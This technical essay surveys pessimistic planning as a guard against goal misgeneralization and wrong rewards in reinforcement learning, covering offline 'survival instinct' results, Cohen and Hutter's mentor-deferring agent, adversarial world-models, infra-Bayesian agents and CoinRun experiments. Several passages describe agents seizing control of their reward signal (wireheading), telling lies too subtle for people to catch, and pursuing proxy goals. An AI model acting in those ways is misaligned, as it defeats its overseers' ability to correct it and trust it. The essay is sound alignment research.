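A set centred on the given reward mostly contains variations on that reward. We could enlarge the set until it includes a different goal, as in the example of the robot that must choose between the end, the coin and a call. The rewards "end" and "coin" differ by 0.9 on each walk and agree on the call, so the distance between them is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27, which is more than any single reward in the problem.

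| Rewards the planner considers | Walks to the end | Walks to the coin | Calls a person | Average return if the designers wanted the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around "end", radius up to 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ball around "end", radius 0.8 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Ball around "end", radius 1.27 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 0.26 |
| Only "end" and "coin" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |

Even with a ball just wide enough to include "coin", the robot still walks to the end most of the time. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so this one also includes rewards under which calling a person is worth −0.77. The robot no longer has a safe option and can only mix risky ones. Its caution was useful with just two candidate rewards because it knew that calling was worth 0.5 under both, and the added uncertainty removes that knowledge.

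Some sets of possible rewards don't change the robot's plan. For example, if the adversary can lower the reward for each action separately by up to the same amount, the worst case is the given reward minus a constant.

A penalty can instead measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from a reference policy d. Derman and colleagues show that penalizing a policy's relative entropy from d also amounts to planning for a worst-case reward. The adversary adds log(d(a)/π(a)) to the reward for action a, which lowers the reward for anything the agent does more often than the reference policy. Like the correlated-proxy penalty, this keeps the agent close to someone else's behaviour. If that person usually went to the coin, the penalty can help even when the written reward is wrong.

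### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Offline reinforcement learning depends heavily on this kind of closeness. The agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything for itself, so it may overestimate actions that the records barely cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to subtract a penalty Γ from the estimated value of each action:

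$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat P \hat V(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of what follows. Γ grows as the records become sparser. It guards against poor estimates of the reward and the transitions, but not against the recorded rewards being the wrong ones.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the recorded rewards are wrong. They replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They then trained agents with five offline algorithms on 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping robots and on 15 robot-arm tasks. Including tuning and other tests, they trained about 16,000 agents.

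The table gives results for the ATAC algorithm, scored by the true reward on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. "Imitation" is a policy trained only to copy the recorded actions.

| Robot and records | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
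| Two-legged walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, several policies mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill and expert mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium-skill hopper records, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The recorded hoppers lasted 457 steps on average, while those trained on zeros or negated rewards nearly always reached the limit of 1,000. With a robot arm, ATAC inserted a peg successfully 82% of the time using the true reward and 92% using the negated one, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time.

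ATAC and PSPI, which are both provably pessimistic, usually did well with wrong rewards, but the score of CQL, a popular alternative, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on the medium-skill walker records when the rewards were zero. Li and colleagues also tuned most of the algorithms separately for each set of records and each kind of reward, choosing the settings with the best true scores. They tried at most four combinations, so the tuning can't explain why agents learned to hop when the rewards were all zero, but a designer without the true reward couldn't have tuned the algorithms this way.

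### Staying where the records go

The hopper's true reward includes 1 for every step it stays upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright. An agent that could explore would presumably learn to fall over immediately. But Li and colleagues had removed the moments of falling from the records they used with wrong rewards, so falling was an unfamiliar outcome.

Suppose a wrong reward function gives a robot −1 for each step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99, so staying up forever is worth −100. If the planner assumes a reward of −0.5 per step in unfamiliar states, falling is worth about −50, and the planner will choose to fall. If it assumes −2 per step, falling is worth about −200, and the planner will choose to stay up. Pessimism protects against the wrong reward only if it assigns unfamiliar states a lower value than the wrong reward assigns to familiar behaviour.

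Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the records a "survival instinct". A pessimistic planner looks further ahead than an imitator. The imitator copies the recorded actions, including those that led to a fall, while the pessimistic planner avoids actions that lead out of the records several steps later.

The information that the robot should move forward comes only from the records, in which the hoppers that stayed up longest also had the highest scores. The half-cheetah can't fall, and all of its recorded runs last 1,000 steps, so it can stay within the records at almost any speed. Its scores dropped sharply when the records mixed slow and fast running.

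The accompanying theorem has two conditions. The algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic, and the records must have a "positive bias". To define the bias, consider the policies that stay within the records, and take those that are best for a wrong reward r̃. The bias condition requires each of them to be nearly as good as the best policy π* under the true reward r:

$$V(\pi^{*}; r) - V(\pi; r) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every such } \pi \text{ and every } \tilde r \text{ in the class considered}$$

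If both conditions hold, the learned policy falls short of π* by at most ε plus an amount that shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The theorem also assumes that the records cover everything π* does, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the records.

The bias condition is very demanding. If the wrong reward is zero everywhere, all policies that stay within the records score the same under it, so the condition requires all of them to be nearly optimal under the true reward. Records of an expert can meet it, as can records from tasks where people stop every run that starts to go badly.

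By the same reasoning, deleting harmful steps from the training data might make an agent safer without a written penalty. Li and colleagues deleted every harmful step from the records of 16 simulated navigation tasks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the permitted level of harm in about half of the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialized methods. But in two tasks where a car drives in a circle, it caused more than five times the permitted harm.

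### When the records favour the wrong goal

Pessimism about unfamiliar outcomes preserves whatever the data contain, good or bad. Li and colleagues warn that if this bias conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. They add that an offline agent can pick up social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not remove them. They also found that more diverse data made agents more sensitive to reward errors, although researchers usually recommend diversity.

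To illustrate both problems, suppose a robot has records of other robots on levels where the coin isn't at the end. It scores each kind of walk by its average reward minus 2/√n, where n is the number of recorded walks of that kind. A walk earns 0.9 if it goes where the reward label indicates and 0 otherwise.

| Recorded walks to the coin | Recorded walks to the end | Reward label | Score for the coin | Score for the end | Choice |
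|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | "End" (wrong) | −0.2 | −1.1 | Coin |
| 100 | 4 | "End" (wrong) | −0.2 | −0.1 | End |
| 1 | 100 | "Coin" (right) | −1.1 | −0.2 | End |

When almost all of the recorded walks go to the coin, pessimism keeps the wrong label from doing harm. Three more walks to the end are enough to remove this protection. If most of the recorded walks go to the end, the same pessimism makes the robot ignore a correct reward.

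Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun is even harder for pessimism to prevent. As with the correlated-proxy penalty, every option on a level with a moved coin would be unfamiliar, so the penalty wouldn't help the robot choose between them. If the network treats the wall at the end of the level as familiar, pessimism might even draw the robot towards it.

The robot arm tests don't contradict this, even though Li and colleagues tested each agent on 50 goals that were absent from its records. The records included runs towards various other goals, so they already contained the information that the arm should go to wherever the goal is. The test is more like training with coins in many places and then putting one somewhere new.

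### Later evidence

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports a similar result in a medical simulation. An offline agent learned to control blood glucose partly from patients' preferences, and the researchers reversed some or all of the preference labels. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that offline pessimism could explain this, but the patients' preferences may also have mattered less than the recorded behaviour to begin with.

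When records are broad enough for the reward to matter, designers can choose where to check it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) divides an offline agent's shortfall into a part fixed by the data and a part due to uncertainty about rewards. Extra labels can reduce only the second part, and they help most on states that the best policy would visit. A few correct labels would be enough for the robot with four recorded walks to the end, if they were on those walks, but labels wouldn't help a robot whose records contain no moved coins.

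Surprisingly, random rewards can also improve some language models without any offline pessimism. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different outcomes, so at least part of the effect depends on what the model had learned before.

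Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think the training method amplifies habits the model already has, while others think the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

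## Pessimism about world-models that predict both events and rewards

Li and colleagues' offline algorithms took the recorded rewards as given, even when those rewards were the negative of the intended ones. Cohen and Hutter instead designed an agent whose hypotheses are world-models that each predict both the next observation and the next reward. A single worst case can therefore cover mistakes about both what an action does and what the result is worth.

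### Planning and deferring

A world-model ν gives probabilities for the next observation o and reward r, based on the next action a and the whole history h up to that point. It uses the history because a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. The agent gives each world-model a prior probability w(ν) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. If w_t(ν) is the model's probability just before step t, its probability afterwards is

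$$w_{t+1}(\nu) = \frac{w_t(\nu)\;\nu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}{\sum_{\nu'} w_t(\nu')\;\nu'(o_t, r_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}$$

where the sum runs over all the world-models.

A model loses probability if it predicts either the observations or the rewards badly. The agent then takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It plans for the worst model in this set, 𝓜ᵝ:

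$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

V is the expected discounted future return, on a scale from 0 to 1. When β is near 0, the agent uses only its most probable model, and when β is near 1, it also plans for models it considers very unlikely.

Such an agent has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which is a person or a known-safe policy that can choose actions on its behalf. The agent has a second set of beliefs about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates X, the value of following that mentor policy in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and defers to the mentor if

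$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

Z is a fresh positive random number, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With that distribution, if X is 0.95 and Y is 0.8, the agent defers 7.5% of the time. It always defers if each of its own options might be worth nothing. To keep it from deferring forever, designers have to make every actual reward slightly larger than 0, though the models may still predict 0.

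### One set for the floor and the coin

Suppose the robot must choose between walking to the end, walking to the coin and calling a person, and that it has four world-models. In two of them the reward is for reaching the end, and in the other two it is for reaching the coin. In each pair, one model has a firm floor, on which a walk succeeds with probability 0.95, and the other has a slippery floor, on which it succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot assigns 60% to "end, firm", 30% to "end, slippery", 7% to "coin, firm" and 3% to "coin, slippery".

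| β | Models in the set | Worst case: end | Worst case: coin | Worst case: call | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "End, firm" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | End |
| 0.85 | Both "end" models | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | End |
| 0.95 | Both "end" models and "coin, firm" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Call |
| 0.98 | All four | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Call |

With β at 0.85, the robot is pessimistic about the floor but not about the goal, because the slippery floor was more probable than the other goal. Nobody told it to treat the two differently. With β at 0.95, the set also includes a model with the other goal, so the robot is pessimistic about both, and that one extra model is enough to make it call.

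If the robot can't call but has a mentor, then with β at 0.95 it defers to the mentor, because both walks have a worst case of 0. It considers only deterministic policies, so it can't choose a walk at random. Nobody has to decide beforehand what a call is worth, a choice that made a big difference in the original version of the example.

The robot can also learn from the reward that follows the mentor's action. If the mentor walks to the coin and the robot receives a reward of 1, both "end" models are ruled out, because they assigned that outcome zero probability. The robot can then walk to the next coin by itself. This requires someone to supply the correct reward on a level where the coin has been moved.

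### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and stops asking for help. They assume that the true environment μ is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy πᵐ is among its mentor policies. With θ_t as the probability of deferring at step t, it is then certain (in the sense of having probability 1) that

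$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \left[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t \to 0$$

Both values start from the agent's situation at time t. If the agent has already broken something irreparable, the result only guarantees that it will do as well as the mentor would from that point. The result also gives no time limit.

The agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter expect similar gains in realistic environments, though they have no experiments to support this. They argue that people often miss patterns in their observations that are at least 99% likely to be real.

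One proposal is to include essentially every probabilistic world-model that a computer program could represent, to make sure that the true environment is among them. Nobody could run the agent, except with a much simpler set of models.

### Doing something for the first time

The main safety result is about events that have never happened before. An event E is anything that a program could recognize from the history and the latest action, such as "the robot opens the drug cabinet". The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

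$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. Suppose a world-model μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 from then on. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. Until E happens, both models predict equally well, so data can't change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough to keep μ_E in the set, any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will do something else or defer to the mentor.

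Designers don't have to define E or know that it is bad, but they need a set of models that includes μ_E. Cohen and Hutter therefore use all models that run within some limit on time and memory, so the theorem covers events that a program can detect within a related limit.

β may need to be extremely close to 1. If c_E is one in a million and w(μ) is 1%, the formula guarantees 99% safety only when 1 − β is at most one in ten billion. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can raise w(μ) by letting the mentor act for a while first, but this doesn't raise c_E.

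On the first level with a moved coin, "the robot runs past a coin that isn't at the end" is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't be the first to do it. This behaviour defines goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and the theorem rules it out even if nobody anticipated it. However, "the robot picks up a coin that isn't at the end" is also unprecedented and about as easy to detect, so the robot won't be the first to do that either. The theorem uses no information about what the designers want, so it applies equally to both events, and the mentor has to do one of them before the robot will. If the mentor runs past the coin, the robot has a precedent for doing the same.

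In a post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that the theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, but it may be much harder to compute and so fall outside the limit. Cohen also accepts that an agent with a safe value of β might never become much better than people. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubts that any method that ignores human values can be both safe enough to prevent every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other methods.

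### Training inside an adversary's model

The same post suggests a practical approximation, in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for pessimism*, a later post by Cohen on the forum LessWrong, develops this into a training method. The agent acts in the real world and collects data. The adversary fits a world-model to this data and, as far as the fit allows, makes the agent's rewards low. The agent then trains inside that model. In symbols, the method looks for

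$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\,:\,L(\nu)\,\le\, L_{\min}+\kappa}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where L(ν) is the model's loss on the data, possibly with a charge for complexity, and L_min is the lowest loss that any model achieves. The allowance κ does the job of β.

In Cohen's main example, designers provide data in which every lie earned the lowest possible return. The most probable explanation may be that people punish the lies they recognize, but the data also fit the hypothesis that every lie earns the lowest return, and the adversary can choose that hypothesis. The agent can then try lies too subtle for any person to catch, and the model will assign them the lowest return. Cohen concludes that "nothing is out of distribution" when the agent trains this way, and that this "changes the game" for goal misgeneralization.

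The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Some world-model that penalizes the unwanted behaviour fits the data well enough to stay within the allowance.
2. The adversary finds this model, or another that penalizes the same behaviour.
3. A policy that avoids the behaviour inside the model also avoids it in the real world.

**A penalizing model stays plausible.** More CoinRun levels with the coin at the end can never rule out "coin", but a prior that favors simpler models might exclude it. If "coin" takes ten more bits to describe than "end", it starts out 1,024 times less probable, and β has to be above 0.999 to include it. Designers won't know the number of bits, so they might set β to allow for more than they expect, to be safe.

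But a generous allowance also lets in strange models, and if every action might plausibly end badly, the agent can't act. Cohen's example is a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The post suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and neutral about the rest. This would deal with models like the ferry one, but designers would have to know which questions to choose. The theorem on unprecedented events was attractive partly because it didn't require them to know this.

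The formula takes an exact minimum, but a real adversary would be a network trained to find world-models with low rewards. Cohen argues that this training pushes the adversary directly towards low rewards, which is a good reason to expect it to find *some* low-reward model. But it might only make the floor slippery, which already lowers the agent's reward, and never find a model in which the goal is different. When the same set covers doubts about both dynamics and rewards, any allowance the adversary uses on one is unavailable for the other.

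On the other hand, a world-model has an advantage over the CoinRun agent that seemed not to represent coins at all. It has to predict what the agent sees, so it needs to represent coins at least well enough to draw them. (Even then, if every coin in training was next to the wall, it might treat the two as one object.)

Michael Cohen recommends RAMBO-RL, an offline method with an adversarial model by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, in the reading list for his Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. There doesn't seem to be a published test of such a method on an agent with a proxy goal.

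The weakest premise seems to be that the policy carries over to the real world. Cohen says that novel actions are in distribution because the agent can try them in the model. But that doesn't cover changes somebody else makes, such as moving a coin. The agent will train on moved coins only if the adversary's model generates them.

The data limit how often a world-model can predict a moved coin. Suppose the data contain 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end, and the allowance admits models up to about 22,000 times less probable than the best one (κ = 10, in natural logarithms). A model that predicts a moved coin in a share p of levels gives the data a lower probability, which adds about 100,000 × p to its loss. This addition can't exceed κ, so p can't exceed 0.0001. An agent that ignored moved coins would then lose at most 0.0001 of its average return in the model, too little to have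 a noticeable effect in most training. This is essentially the situation in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy goal can survive ordinary training.

The problem is much smaller if the agent keeps training or planning after it sees the new level. The moved coin is then part of its history, and the adversary can assign different rewards to each walk from there. Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent learns and plans at every step, but a policy that designers train and then freeze does not.

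Many agents also judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward. *Reward Function Design* links goal misgeneralization to the estimate's errors in unfamiliar situations, which is where novel plans lead. Training inside the adversary's model should help because it trains the estimate on plans that nobody has carried out, though only in situations the model can generate.

### The state of the world or the signal that reports it

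When people send an agent a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people. No observation can refute this conclusion. The agent then has a reason to take control of its reward, which researchers call wireheading.

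Cohen and Hutter discussed an example in which an operator in Oxford types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward will match the operator's satisfaction, and another predicts that it will match whatever somebody types. Both predict every reward correctly as long as the operator types rewards that match their satisfaction.

Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 under both models, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under "keyboard" and 0 under "satisfaction". An agent that averages over the models will seize the keyboard if its credence in "keyboard" is above 70%, and it might do so at a lower credence to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values the seizure at 0 and works honestly.

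This is probably the most attractive use of pessimism over world-models, because the two models disagree about the reward but both predict high reward for a safe option. But the "keyboard" model is the accurate one, since the agent does receive whatever number somebody types. If the agent ever seized the keyboard, its next reward would confirm "keyboard" and contradict "satisfaction". Its good behaviour depends on a false prediction that it never tests, so assuming that the true environment is in the set of models doesn't help to keep "satisfaction" there. The theorem on unprecedented events would still cover seizing the keyboard, through a model in which rewards stop afterwards, but Cohen expects that to need a much higher β.

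Ordinary mistakes could make the agent drop the "satisfaction" model. Suppose the agent has a camera on the keyboard, and a satisfied operator hits the wrong key. Only "keyboard" predicts the resulting reward. If "satisfaction" allows for one slip in every 100 rewards, each slip makes it about 100 times less probable relative to "keyboard". After five slips it is ten billion times less probable, and an agent with a β of 0.999 will no longer consider it.

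*Safety cases for pessimism* proposes training data in which attempts to tamper with feedback always earned minimal return. This data would fit both a world-model in which only failed tampering earns the minimum and one in which all tampering does, and the adversary could choose the second, harsher model. The data must not include any successful attempt. The harsher model also has to assign minimal return to forms of tampering that the data never showed. Grabbing a keyboard, for example, doesn't look much like the tampering described in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where an agent replaces the program that computes its reward with one that always returns the maximum.

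Cohen and Hutter call their argument informal and don't claim to have settled the matter. The 2022 paper discusses several possible remedies, including risk aversion, and raises concerns about all of them.

### When the true model isn't in the set

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents that can't represent the true environment, perhaps because it contains other agents as complicated as they are. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are imprecise, meaning that each can contain several ways of evaluating a policy. For a return function f, one such evaluation is

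$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

where μ is now any probability distribution over histories and λ is a weight. The offset b keeps account of value from possibilities that later observations excluded, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan. The agent picks the policy whose lowest evaluation is highest. Designers decide which doubts it averages over and which it leaves to the worst case, and the second kind need no probabilities.

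In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that started out certain of one extreme case. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

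A more informative experiment had one arm that gave a reward 70% of the time and another that gave one 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case about whether the world was safe or risky, but averaged over which arm was better. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

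| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, but had about 100 times that Bayesian's median regret when most were safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent would fall between the two designs. With a prior of 1% on risky worlds, its set of world-models would initially include a risky world only if β was at least 0.99.

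Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose optimally at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance.

None of these experiments involved doubt about the goal. The agent didn't know how often an arm would give a reward or whether it was a trap, but under every hypothesis a reward was worth 1 and a catastrophe −1,000. Every evaluation in the formula also uses the same return function f. To represent doubt about whether the goal is "end" or "coin", designers would have to include the intended goal in the history that f scores, even when the agent never observes it.

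## Explicit reward estimates and the objective implicit in a trained policy

The infra-Bayesian agent scores histories with a return function that its designers wrote, so they could rewrite it to cover more than one goal. A trained CoinRun agent contains no such function. It is a network that maps an image of the game to a probability for each button, and "reach the end" only describes the behavior those probabilities produce.

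### Where a worst case can go

A planner with a stored reward estimate can choose its action by a rule such as

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ Q_r(s,a)$$

where Q_r(s,a) is the return that the planner expects under reward r if it takes action a in state s and plans on from there. Suppose the robot that can call a person starts with only "end" in the set ℛ. If its designers add "coin", it stops walking to the end and calls, and nobody has to retrain it.

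A policy trained end to end computes something else:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp f_\theta(o,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp f_\theta(o,a')}$$

Here o is the observation, θ is the network's weights, and f_θ(o,a) is the logit, a number the network outputs for action a. The logits determine how often the agent takes each action. They don't give each action's value under different rewards, so the minimum over rewards can't be computed from them. To make this agent take account of "coin", designers have to train it further or edit the network by hand.

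### The training reward, the critic and the actor

Many trained agents do store an estimate that looks a little like a reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the CoinRun agents, trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates the return V(s) from each state. In its simplest form, the critic's part in training is to judge whether an action turned out better than expected:

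$$A_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If this number is positive, training makes the action more likely. The actor needs the critic only during training and acts without it afterwards.

The training reward, the critic's estimates and the actor's implicit objective can therefore all differ, and in CoinRun they did. The reward was for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was passable, the critic's estimate peaked while the agent was touching the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got that far. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

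They point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values. A pessimistic critic, or a set of critics, would therefore not directly protect an agent that no longer consults it. Designers could let the critic choose the moves, but with this critic the agent would presumably stop at the wall and still miss the coin.

A critic is also a poor substitute for a reward estimate because V depends on the transitions and the agent's policy as well as the reward. A low value for a coin could mean that the coin gives no reward or that the agent usually falls into a pit on the way to it.

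### Asking for help at the wrong moment

An agent with no stored reward might still detect that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. In the CoinRun test by Trinh and colleagues, a weak agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. At any time step, it could ask an expert that had trained with coins in random places to choose its action for that step. The researchers tested the agent on random-coin levels from 1,000 seeds. Reaching the coin scored 10 and anything else scored 0. Asking didn't lower the score, so they compared methods for deciding when to ask at equal rates of asking.

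Five methods used the weak agent's uncertainty about its next action. The agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability or a low logit, when the action it had just sampled had a low probability or a low logit, or when its action probabilities had high entropy. The thresholds came from the original levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its top probability was below the 20th percentile of its top probabilities in training.

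That threshold was set so that the agent would have asked for help in 20% of steps in training. On the new levels, it asked in very nearly 20% of steps, and other percentiles gave similar matches, so moving the coin had hardly changed how uncertain the agent was overall.

All five methods did better than never asking the expert for help, but worse than asking at random, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Most of their requests came at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because more of them came early in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

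Uncertainty about actions is a bad measure of uncertainty about goals. Suppose an agent runs past a coin with probability 0.98 and does something else with probability 0.02. The entropy is about 0.10 nats. If the agent then meets an obstacle, it may pass it on each side half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it asks for help when entropy is high, it would ask at the obstacle, where either side is equally good, and not at the coin.

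Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, a method that fits a tight sphere around familiar observations and flags any that fall far from its centre. On raw images, it barely beat the action-based methods, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. On the weak agent's internal features, it did better, but only about as well as random requests. Its requests showed no relation to whether a coin had appeared in the middle of the level.

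They trained two asking strategies directly on the random-coin levels, which would be unrealistic, to find out how much better such a strategy could be. Both did far better than every other method, and better even than the expert playing alone.

| What the asking strategy could see | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

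The strategy that received the image had learned to ask about coins. The one that received only the weak agent's features tended to ask near ledges instead. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good way to find coins without detecting them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't capture the coin's existence.

That evidence is indirect. A strategy that does well by asking near ledges may not have needed traces of the coin, and a more direct test would train a separate network to locate the coin from the features. But the explanation is plausible, because in training the coin gave the agent no information that the end wall didn't. Tracking the cheese was more useful for the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, since the cheese moved around a little in training. That network did track the cheese, but it still often went to the corner.

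An agent can be confidently wrong about its goal whether or not it represents what its designers wanted. If it doesn't represent what they wanted, no threshold on its internal state will make it ask about it.

In a larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, this time with a penalty for requests. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the most successful. When they trained asking strategies on the test environments, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. They infer that an agent trained only to do a task alone doesn't learn easily usable information about its own uncertainty. However, many of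 these environments changed the task's difficulty rather than the relation between two goals, so the study is mostly about competence.

### Writing down more than one goal

Designers can construct the alternatives themselves instead of looking for doubt that the agent may not have. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with ACE, an algorithm for extending concepts to new environments. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it learned which situations gave a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no rewards. It mostly went right, and it saved images from the first 50 steps of each level.

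ACE used these unlabelled images to produce two reward functions that fit the original levels, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to reaching the coin. Armstrong and colleagues don't publish the proprietary algorithm, but they place it among methods that train several models to rely on different features. One such method, DivDis, gives a network several outputs and penalizes shared information between them on unlabelled data. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so only the images with moved coins can make two such outputs differ.

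Two agents then used the pair of rewards. A "prudent" agent maximized their average. For the other agent, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each reward and picked the correct reward. That agent trained with the chosen reward for 100,000 more steps on levels with moved coins. The table gives results on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.50% |
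| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row is high because many coins lie on the way to the end. Armstrong and colleagues report that the last agent improved on standard training more than fourfold, but this compares gains over the first row, 16.20 points against 3.63. Some of the gain may also come from practice on the new kind of level, which the standard agent never had. They don't report a score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses are due to a wrong goal. Their agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, which is a better sign than the scores.

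The result supports making the alternative rewards explicit more than it supports pessimism. An agent can satisfy both rewards by collecting the coin on its way to the end, and averaging the rewards would favor this just as maximin would. The case is harder when the goals conflict, because the agent then needs either a safe option or the person to choose between the goals.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old language model, in place of a person. They trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese inside a top-right region whose size they varied. They showed GPT-4 some of the agent's paths and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, it identified the confound between the cheese and its location.

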